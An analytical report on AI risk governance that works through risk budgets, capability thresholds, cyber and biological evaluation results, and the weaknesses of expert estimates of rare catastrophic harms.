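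But a dollar of expected harm from ransomware is not always equivalent to a dollar from biology. A trade that leaves expected harm unchanged can make an enormous disaster more likely, or move the harm from companies to people who never use AI. The evidence for the biological estimate is also much weaker. If the true figure were three times the estimate, the model would add $1.8 billion of biological harm, and the unused cyber budget would cover very little of it.

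The shares should also be set before a company sees its test results. A company that can redraw them afterwards can usually find a division that lets its model pass, unless the total risk is too high. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement for the acceptable level of risk, which companies choose themselves but have to define in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this critical because it keeps companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release decision.

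A complete ban on trading between scenarios would waste budget. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator revise the shares at fixed intervals and publish its reasons, but not while a model is awaiting release. The regulator could also set an exchange rate for trades. If biological harm has four times the weight of ransomware harm, a company would have to give up $4 of its ransomware share for each dollar it adds to its biological share.

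### What developers and regulators have published

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical risk budget divided among threat scenarios, mainly because none has published a total to divide.

Researchers have come closer to dividing the budget. Murray and colleagues recommend using a set of representative risk models. Analysts would work out how each modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then convert the general limit into a limit for that scenario. For example, if grid sabotage had a share of $200 million and the modelled attack accounted for a tenth of the harm from grid sabotage, the limit for that attack would be $20 million. Their outline doesn't include a formula for dividing the total among categories. They also acknowledge that they have no estimate of total risk to compare with a tolerance, because they covered fewer scenarios to make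 each one detailed enough to estimate.

Stelling and colleagues advise companies to state the most risk they will accept in each domain, and would allow the same maximum for all of them. Without a total, these maximums do not divide a budget, and a company that adds a fifth domain accepts more risk overall. Campos and colleagues suggest that limits could use economic damage for cyberattacks and casualties for biology. These units suit their domains, but dividing one budget between them requires putting a dollar value on a death. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, the $400 million biology share in the invented example would allow about 46 expected deaths a year.

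## From a scenario's share to a capability threshold

Once a scenario has a share of the risk budget, analysts can compare that share with the harm the panel expects at each level of capability. The threshold is the first level where the harm is larger:

threshold = the lowest level c for which u(c) > b

Here u(c) is the estimated harm per year that a model at level c would add, and b is the scenario's share. The levels could be tasks of increasing difficulty, like the five that the ransomware panel considered for each value.

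Dividing $800 million equally among three scenarios gave ransomware $267 million a year. Suppose a panel has estimated how much harm, in millions of dollars a year, a publicly released model would add at each of five levels. The panel thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is above its 90th-percentile estimate.

| Level | Mean estimate | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
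| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 8,000 |

Two companies with the same expert panel and the same $267 million share can set different thresholds. A company that compares the mean with the share puts its threshold at level 4, the first level where the mean exceeds the share, at $600 million. A company that uses the 90th percentile puts it at level 2, where the 90th percentile is $400 million. The first company could release a level 3 model without further safeguards, although a 7% higher mean at level 3 would have moved its threshold there.

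Models may cross the two levels between the thresholds quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if tasks at each level were twice as long as those at the level below, models would take a little over nine months to get from the cautious threshold to the other one.

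### Choosing between the mean and a cautious estimate

The mean is the natural choice for a budget written in expected harm. A regulator who uses the 90th percentile also wants to be fairly sure that the true harm is below the limit.

A panel of seven would produce the figures for level 2 if six members expected $50 million of harm and one expected $400 million. Under the mean rule, the seventh member raises the estimate from $50 million to $100 million, but the model still passes. Under the cautious rule, that member alone stops the model, because one person is 14% of the panel.

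Suppose four more people join and also expect $50 million. The worried member is now only 9% of the panel, so the 90th percentile falls to $50 million, while the mean is $82 million. The 90th percentile, which was the cautious rule, is now more lenient than the mean. A regulator who wants to be cautious should therefore compare the share with whichever figure is higher.

A company can also use both rules for different decisions. Passing the cautious threshold could require cheap steps, such as more testing and getting safeguards ready, and passing the mean threshold could require putting those safeguards in place or holding the model back. In the example, the company would start preparing at level 2. It needs to start early because a new model can be several levels above the last one.

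### How restricted access moves the threshold

The estimates in the table assume public release. Safeguards or restricted access may reduce the harm to a fraction s of what public release would cause, called the model's exposure. If so, the threshold is the lowest level at which s × u(c) exceeds the scenario's share.

| Release | Exposure s | Threshold, mean rule | Threshold, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
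| Open weights | 2 | Level 3 | Level 1 |
| Public access | 1 | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Moderate safeguards | 0.5 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Strong safeguards | 0.25 | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Vetted users only | 0.1 | None of the five | Level 4 |

Halving the exposure doesn't change the threshold under the mean rule, because half of $600 million is still more than $267 million. To see how strong the safeguards must be, a company can divide the share by the harm:

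s_max = b / u(c)

At level 4, exposure must fall to 45% of public access under the mean rule and to 9% under the cautious rule. At level 5, the figures are 18% and 3%.

A company has to be clear about which exposure its threshold assumes. If it has already raised its threshold from level 4 to level 5 because it vets its users, it can't cite the vetting again when a model reaches level 5.

Restricting access also keeps this capability from criminals for only a limited time. In mid-2026, The Decoder reported that open-weight models had matched the cyber performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months in 2025, though it warned that open models might not repeat the largest recent jumps so quickly. Once an open model reaches level 4, criminals who failed the vetting can use it instead. The restrictions still limit what the company's own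 model adds, but the total harm from AI rises anyway.

### A worked calculation for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues made this kind of calculation for all cybercrime in July 2026. They used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced that April, as their example. They divided an estimated $500 billion a year of existing harm among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage by states. For each kind, the harm that the model would add is

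added harm = q × N₀ × P × h

N₀ is the number of attempts a year without AI, and q is the fraction by which AI increases that number. P and h have their usual meanings, but P applies only to the extra attempts. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $19.2 billion. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts, 10% more with AI, a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, which comes to $12 billion. The total added for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year under public access.

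They compared this with $1 billion, a figure they took from California's SB 53. To stay below that figure, the model's exposure would have to fall to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, of public access. Every estimate of added harm is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, which is uncertain. The table shows the results for that baseline and for both ends of its range, in billions of dollars a year.

| Release | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
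|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Inside the company only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

With the lowest baseline, exposure of about 7% would be enough, and with the highest, it would have to be about 0.7%.

These inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own guesses, which they call priors. They did not consult a panel, and want others to replace their numbers with elicited estimates, records of real attacks and audits of safeguards. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm would add up to $500 billion. They have no source for the exposure values. For vetted access, they assumed that only 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers would remain. If 3% remained, the total for vetted access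 would rise from $0.32 billion to more than $1 billion.

The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, because the $67.9 billion is a yearly total while the law's $1 billion applies to a single incident. Most of the total comes from attacks that cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a reference point, which nobody has chosen as a limit on yearly harm from AI.

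They are most confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, because it does with every baseline in the table. It would still be about $18 billion if better defences cancelled out all the added harm from the less skilled attackers. Nearly all of that $18 billion depends on the 60% success rate against large companies, which they took from a simulated attack. When they multiplied the steps of a ransomware scenario, they got only 8.4% for what they regard as the same quantity. Using 8.4% reduces the $18 billion to about $2.8 billion. Using the lowest baseline as well reduces it to under $0.6 billion, so the conclusion fails if all three changes are made together, although it holds under any one of them.

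Other changes would raise the total. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would keep working without AI. If existing criminals also used the model and succeeded as often as the newcomers in the six kinds of attack by less skilled and professional criminals, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

### A floor that rests on a test

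Anterola and colleagues also propose a floor, a minimum threshold that every company would have to adopt. Their dollar estimates can't determine where to set it, because estimated harm is far above their reference point even at the bottom of the scale. They did not link harm from less skilled attackers, $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion, to any test result. A model that never completed the simulated attack would therefore still add an estimated $49.9 billion, about fifty times the reference point.

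The proposed floor requires a company to add safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all. In this test, which AISI built and named The Last Ones, a model has to take over a network of computers in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. No model completed it before April 2026, when Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

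The case for this floor is that going from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it is a real change in what a model can do. The floor is also harder to dispute than a success rate such as 5%, because someone would have to justify that number. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The proposed floor would have applied to both models.

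Models get further in this attack with more computing power, so Anterola and colleagues fix the amount at 100 million tokens. Otherwise, a company could stay below the floor by ending its tests early.

The number of attempts matters just as much. To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would apply the floor only if the range of success rates consistent with the results has a lower end above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one completion is still enough to apply the floor. The greater danger is that a model capable of the task fails every attempt by chance. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

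### Why biology has no floor yet

A test can serve as a floor only if the best models have not mastered it, people outside the company that made it have confirmed that it works, and it measures something close to the actual harm. Anterola and colleagues say that The Last Ones met all three conditions in July 2026, although no independent group had repeated the results. They could not find a biological test that met all three.

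Models already do about as well as they can on long written questions about biological threats. They have room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the best models score about 52%, but that test barely measures the ability to obtain materials or release a virus. Anthropic's trials, in which people plan an attack with a model's help, cover more of the process, but outsiders can't repeat them. People helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of Anthropic's signal level of 2, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance.

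Anterola and colleagues suggest a possible floor for use once a panel has estimated each stage. A model would reach it if, at the 90th percentile of the estimates, it at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest stages: acquisition, formulation and delivery. But a doubling isn't comparable with a share of a risk budget, because the harm it adds depends on the baseline. Doubling a yearly harm of ten deaths adds ten deaths, while doubling 4,000 adds 4,000. The paper gives no values for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack, so readers can't use it to calculate the added deaths.

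Righetti's model of bioterrorism does supply one, but the resulting threshold is too small to measure in practice. At $8.75 million per life, a biological share of $267 million allows about 31 expected deaths a year. With Righetti's central values, each percentage-point rise in the proportion of science graduates who could make influenza virus adds about 780 expected deaths a year, so the threshold would be a rise of 0.04 percentage points. A trial would need about a million graduates in each group to detect a rise that small, and any effect that a trial of practical size could detect would already be far over the limit.

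Anterola and colleagues set a floor for automated AI research without estimating harm. A company reaches it when its models improve at five times the usual rate for at least three months. That produces as much extra progress as doubling the rate for a year, so the floor roughly reconciles OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's. On Anthropic's own capability index, its models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the floor. The floor is meant to be one that all three leading companies have implicitly accepted, so the harm at that point could be above or below what society would tolerate.

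### When a test stops telling models apart

Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench, the set of security puzzles used in the earlier pilot, because the best models already solved about 93% of it. When new models all score near the top of a test, the test is saturated, and a company can't use it to tell which of two models is more dangerous.

Zero Energy, AISI's harder replacement for The Last Ones, lasted no longer before models solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the simulated network, AISI's most secure, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no weakness for a model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports success in all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's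 runs and all 11 of GPT-6 Astra's finished runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

How saturation affects a threshold depends on whether the threshold is within the test's range. Suppose the hardest task in a test matches level 3 of the ransomware example. A model that solves every task could be at level 3, 4 or 5, so it could add anything from $250 million to $1.5 billion a year. If the threshold is at level 2, the model has clearly crossed it and the company must add safeguards. But the company can't tell how strong they need to be, since a level 3 model needs none under the mean rule and a level 5 model needs its exposure cut to 18%.

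If the threshold is at level 4, a perfect score no longer shows that a model is below it. The company should then assume that the model has crossed the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. OpenAI took roughly this approach before releasing Astra. Early tests could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, so OpenAI scaled up its safeguard testing to match that level.

Models with the same score can still differ in how long a run takes and how much it costs. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 23 runs with the first model and 59 with the second. That difference affects the number of attempts in the risk equation, even though the success rate is at its maximum for both models. Panels that estimate harm only from the hardest task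 a model can solve would miss this difference.

Harder tests also remain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding new flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A threshold could be set anywhere in that range. But on Zero Energy, models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few releases, so a company waiting for a 30% success rate would have had no warning. Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 before Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack for the first time.

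Replacing a saturated test takes time. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and it estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles in slightly less time than that. Analysts also have to link the new test's results to harm. They can run both tests on several older models to see which results correspond, but only for levels that the old test could measure. Above those levels, they have to ask the panel again. A threshold should therefore have an expiry condition, such as any model solving 80% of the test, so that work on the replacement begins while the old test is still useful.

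### Replacing the cut-off with a network of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to thresholds that depend on a single cut-off. A model just below such a threshold counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, although the evidence about both is uncertain. They propose using Bayesian networks instead, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities joined by arrows that show which ones affect which. Each quantity has a probability for each of its possible states, and new evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others.

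In their phishing example, the network includes how well a model writes and how well a company filters its email, both of which affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. They cite a study in which 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated phishing emails, the same as for emails written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If every company had a filter that good, fewer than 2% of the people targeted would see the automated email and click. The network can account for this effect of filtering, which a test of how well a model writes phishing emails would miss.

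A small invented network shows how updating works. Suppose that a model would add $600 million of harm a year if it can write phishing emails as well as an expert, and $100 million if it can't. Before testing, analysts give it a 20% chance of having this ability, so the expected harm is 0.2 × $600 million + 0.8 × $100 million = $200 million a year, which is within the scenario's share of $267 million.

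The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, along with 30% of models without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

The expected harm rises to $314 million, which exceeds the share. Later, a trial with real employees gives a result that is half as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it. The probability falls to 27% and the expected harm to $236 million, so the model is acceptable again. If the company had used a fixed threshold on the first test, it could not have taken the trial into account.

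The company still needs a cut-off when it uses the network, because it has to release the model or hold it back. In this example, the decision changes when the probability of expert ability passes 33%. The cut-off now applies to estimated harm instead of a test score. This is better in principle because the budget limits harm. It also makes saturation less damaging, because analysts can add new tests without discarding the rest of the network.

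It also makes the threshold harder to check. An outside tester can repeat a simulated attack, but an auditor checking the network has to examine every probability in it. A company that dislikes the result can look for more evidence until the estimate falls below the limit. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to list in advance which evidence it will use and when it will update the network. Simple tests such as The Last Ones could still set a floor that no later evidence can override.

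Jackson and colleagues use the phishing network only as an illustration and don't propose a definitive threshold. They note that researchers can't check such a network against past cases, because no records exist of AI risks reaching an intolerable level. The network's structure would also have to change regularly as attackers and defenders adapt. They found no standard way to turn a test result into a probability, so a real network would need experts to supply figures like the 90% and 30% in the example.

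## Why expert estimates of rare harms are weak

Unlike weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained, people who estimate rare harms may work for a whole career without seeing an outcome that corrects them. Suppose a panel estimates that a new AI model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological catastrophe, and a regulator sets a capability threshold on that basis. If 30 years then pass without a catastrophe, the regulator will have learned almost nothing about whether the panel was right.

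### What a record without catastrophes can show

If the yearly chance of an event is p and the years are independent, the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So after 30 years without an event, we can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 10%. After n such years the upper limit is roughly 3 / n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an event. Lowering it to 0.16%, Righetti's baseline for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by lone bioterrorists, would take nearly 1,900 years.

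A record without catastrophes also does little to settle a disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, another puts it at one in 100, and the regulator trusts them equally. The chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is 99.7% if the first expert is right and 74% if the second is. By Bayes' rule, such a record would raise the regulator's trust in the first expert only from 50% to 57%. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the second expert by 100 to one, but the threshold would already have failed.

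Scoring rules barely distinguish the two experts either. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 if the event doesn't happen). After a year without the event, the two experts' scores differ by 0.0001. Luck on a single election question would affect their scores far more.

Engineers gather evidence about rare failures by observing many copies of the same system. Four hundred reactors, for example, provide 400 reactor-years of experience every year. There is only one world in which to observe harm from AI, and the risk changes with each generation of models, so even the years without serious harm are not all evidence about the same level of risk.

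The best response is to test the parts of an estimate that concern frequent events, such as success in a simulated attack or a laboratory trial. But someone still has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how far a pathogen would spread. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists validation among the field's unanswered questions.

### How people judge small probabilities

Without feedback, estimates of rare harms depend on how well people judge small chances unaided. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. About 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges, when only 2% should have.

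In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and had them state the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of 1,000 to one were wrong 12% to 19% of the time. When the stated odds were a thousand times higher, at a million to one, the error rate was only two or three times lower, at 4% to 10%.

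People also respond weakly to differences between tiny numbers. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001), participants read about a chemical plant whose yearly chance of a deadly accident was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. People who saw different figures rated the plant about equally dangerous. They were more sensitive to the differences when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar risks. The participants were judging figures they had been given, but experts who have to estimate such figures presumably need the same feel for the differences.

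Experts also have trouble estimating probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities (2013)* describes doctors doing this for a model of cancer of the oesophagus. When asked to mark several estimates on one line from 0 to 1, the doctors tended to space the marks in a way that looked pleasing. Some Cybench panellists felt a similar pull when they raised their estimates with each harder puzzle. The doctors also found it hard or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands.

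The response scale can matter far more than this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the 2022 tournament announced in its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten examples that included a coin toss, a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying by lightning, and rarer events. The medians fell to one in 15 million for extinction and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

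The new format came with examples of very unlikely events, so the experiment can't establish whether the format or the examples caused most of the change in the answers. A further test could separate the two effects by showing the same examples as percentages. Either way, these respondents can't have been simply reporting a stable belief.

Experts and practised forecasters probably have firmer views, which would reduce the effect, but even a thousandth of it would be a factor of 600 or more. There is at least evidence that wording affects AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* gave a probability and asked for a year in some questions, and gave a year and asked for a probability in others. The two formats are logically equivalent, but the researchers answered them differently.

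An analyst can ask each expert in both formats, with familiar risks marked at several points on the scale, and go back to the expert if the two answers differ widely. Training and practice also help. In a three-year geopolitical tournament with thousands of forecasters, confidence exceeded accuracy by only about three percentage points. But most of the questions were about events far more likely than one in 10,000, so the result is much better evidence that experts can judge the common steps in a risk model than that they can judge the rare ones.

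### Why two panels in 2026 seem to disagree

Two large groups of experts have recently estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 2030. One comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The other took part in a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

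| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When experts answered | May–June 2026 | September–November 2025 |
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | More than 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
| Object of the question | AI-caused catastrophe as a whole | Each of 24 AI risks separately |
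| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
| Result | 0.3% by 2030 | At least 10% within five years for 18 of the 24 |

The highest of the 18 figures in the MIT study is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. That is about 70 times the institute's 0.3%, and the lowest figure is over 30 times the institute's.

Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. The institute's threshold is around 800 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity, and nothing in the past century has killed that share within five years. Disasters that kill a million people are much more common. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four pandemics of that size in the past hundred years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any five years is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, even without AI.

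Expert estimates can depend heavily on how the harm is defined. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel put the chance of such an event coming by 2031, if it happens, at one in four, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The same panel's estimate for roughly the same period was 0.3% under a different definition, so the fiftyfold difference is not due to the choice of experts.

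That comparison is imperfect because 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million. But the MIT definition has the same $100 billion limit and adds harms such as "authoritarian lock-in" or a global loss of privacy. These additions matter because the experts put five risks above 10% even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, and three of the five were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Few people would expect any of these three to kill a million people by 2030.

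The MIT experts may also have added up losses over the five years, while the institute asked about a single event. The difference is large for cyberattacks. The institute's experts forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If we draw straight lines between their forecasts for individual years, total losses over 2026–2030 are about $70 billion higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Including losses the FBI doesn't count could easily raise that difference above $100 billion. An expert who added up losses could reasonably give a much higher figure than 21% and still agree with the institute's panel about mass deaths.

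The format of the MIT question may have raised the answers further. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread them evenly would give catastrophe 20%. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed that people's answers lean towards an even split. An expert who believed the chance was 1%, but moved only halfway towards it from 20%, would answer 10.5%. This bias may help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, even with precautions.

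Saeri and colleagues also reported means instead of medians, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised the figures. They have published their data, so other researchers can measure this effect.

Selection bias is the hardest problem to measure. In the two trackable recruitment channels, 163 of 826 people completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. If the 20% who answered gave an average estimate of 15%, and the 80% who didn't would have averaged 5%, a survey of everyone would have given an average of 7%. A twofold effect like this is plausible, but the study can't confirm it.

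Definitions could therefore explain a factor of up to about fifty. Format, averaging and selection could each plausibly add a factor of two or more, and together they could explain the rest of the gap. These factors shouldn't all be multiplied together, because the product would be larger than the gap. To separate their effects, researchers would have to ask both panels the same question, then change the definition and the format one at a time.

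One real difference may remain after the corrections. The MIT figures are for separate risks, so the chance that at least one becomes catastrophic is at least 21.5%, the highest single figure. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks overlap and they did not ask about the combined chance. But a combined chance much above 21.5% would be hard to reconcile with the institute's 16%, even allowing for the wider definition of harm.

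Other people who quote the figures tend to leave out the definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". A regulator who treated that 20% as the chance of a million deaths would calculate 200,000 expected deaths, even though the figure also covers financial losses and damage to democracy. Other writers use different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal to count 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe.

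### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

Forecasters can still disagree widely when they use the same definitions and answer the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts on several global risks, and paid them to make forecasts and persuade one another.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
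| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' figure was about eight times as high. The institute reports that discussion changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants later complained that colleagues had written their notes hastily and that replies took more than a week, so a better-run discussion might have achieved more. But in a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

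People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general sense of how dangerous the world is could explain this pattern, but knowledge of AI can't. Such a general sense would push one person's estimates for every step of a risk model in the same direction.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risks as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). These differences don't show which group was right. Specialists are concerned partly because of what they know, and partly because people who already think extinction is likely have a good reason to study it.

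The organisers had hoped to use forecasts of nearer events to judge whom to trust, but the people most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. Checking those forecasts therefore can't do much to show which group is more reliable. The institute checked the first batch of short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated how fast AI would improve. This is a reason to distrust low risk estimates that depend on slow progress, though it doesn't show how much to raise them.

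Another substitute for feedback is to score forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls reciprocal scoring. In the tournament, the forecasters who did best on this measure gave lower estimates of every risk. The method produces a score immediately and rewards people for understanding views they don't share. However, it can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes, and a forecaster who notices such a mistake loses points for answering accordingly.

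### The chance that the model is wrong

Even if every expert is well calibrated, the risk model that combines their answers may be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the calculated result. They write the full probability as

P = (1 − e) × p + e × q

where p is the risk according to the model, e is the chance that the model is flawed, and q is the risk if it is. Suppose a model gives one in a million, there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

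0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the chance of error. Refining the model until it gives one in ten million would lower the total only to about ten in a million. And an error in the other direction can't compensate, because even if the flawed model had hidden a risk of zero, correcting for it would remove only a hundredth of one in a million.

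Such flaws occur even in careful work. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. They expected a yield of roughly six megatons, but the lithium reacted and the yield was about 15. More precise values for the rest of the calculation would not have corrected this error.

One objection is that e, the chance that an argument is flawed, and q, the risk if it is, are also guesses. If e is 1% and q is 10%, the total risk can't fall below one in a thousand, and someone could use that reasoning to condemn almost any technology. Analysts can limit this problem by taking q from an outside source, such as how often comparable events have happened. They can also use a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two independent arguments both give a risk of one in a million and each has a 1% chance of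 being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. With q at one in a thousand, adding the second argument lowers the total risk from about eleven in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

Model error matters less for larger estimates. Righetti's central values put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1.1%. A 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 5% would raise that to about 1.5%, a smaller change than the uncertainty in several of Righetti's inputs. The possibility of model error most weakens claims that a risk is negligible, which are the claims a company needs in order to stay below a strict threshold.

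### Who is on the panel and what they know

Nobody has direct experience of an AI-caused catastrophe, so organisers choose experts for their knowledge of related subjects. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which makes it harder to decide who is qualified. Saeri and colleagues required two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, which favours people who already think the subject is important enough to work on.

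The field is also new and small, so two studies may agree partly because some of the same people took part in both. Malcolm Murray, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Marta Ziosi have each co-written papers on AI risk modelling or management, and all four also co-wrote the MIT study. Many of the people who wrote that study also served on its panel. Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting from neighbouring professions, such as insurance, criminal investigation and hospital security, and by publishing how many people declined.

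Conflicts of interest can bias estimates in either direction. An employee of an AI company may gain from a low estimate, while a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money after a high one. Nine of the 227 MIT experts who named their type of employer worked at frontier AI companies. If frontier company employees made up the same share of the people rating that risk, and all of them had answered zero, they would have lowered a mean of 21.5% by less than a percentage point. One person on a panel of nine, like the one for ransomware, has almost three times as much influence as those employees combined.

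Delphi studies keep answers anonymous so that junior experts can disagree with famous ones, but this makes conflicts of interest harder to examine because readers can't compare company employees' answers with everyone else's. An organiser could keep names secret and still publish the average answers for each type of employer. If a threshold decides whether a particular product can be sold, it would be simpler to exclude the seller's staff from the vote and let them give evidence instead.

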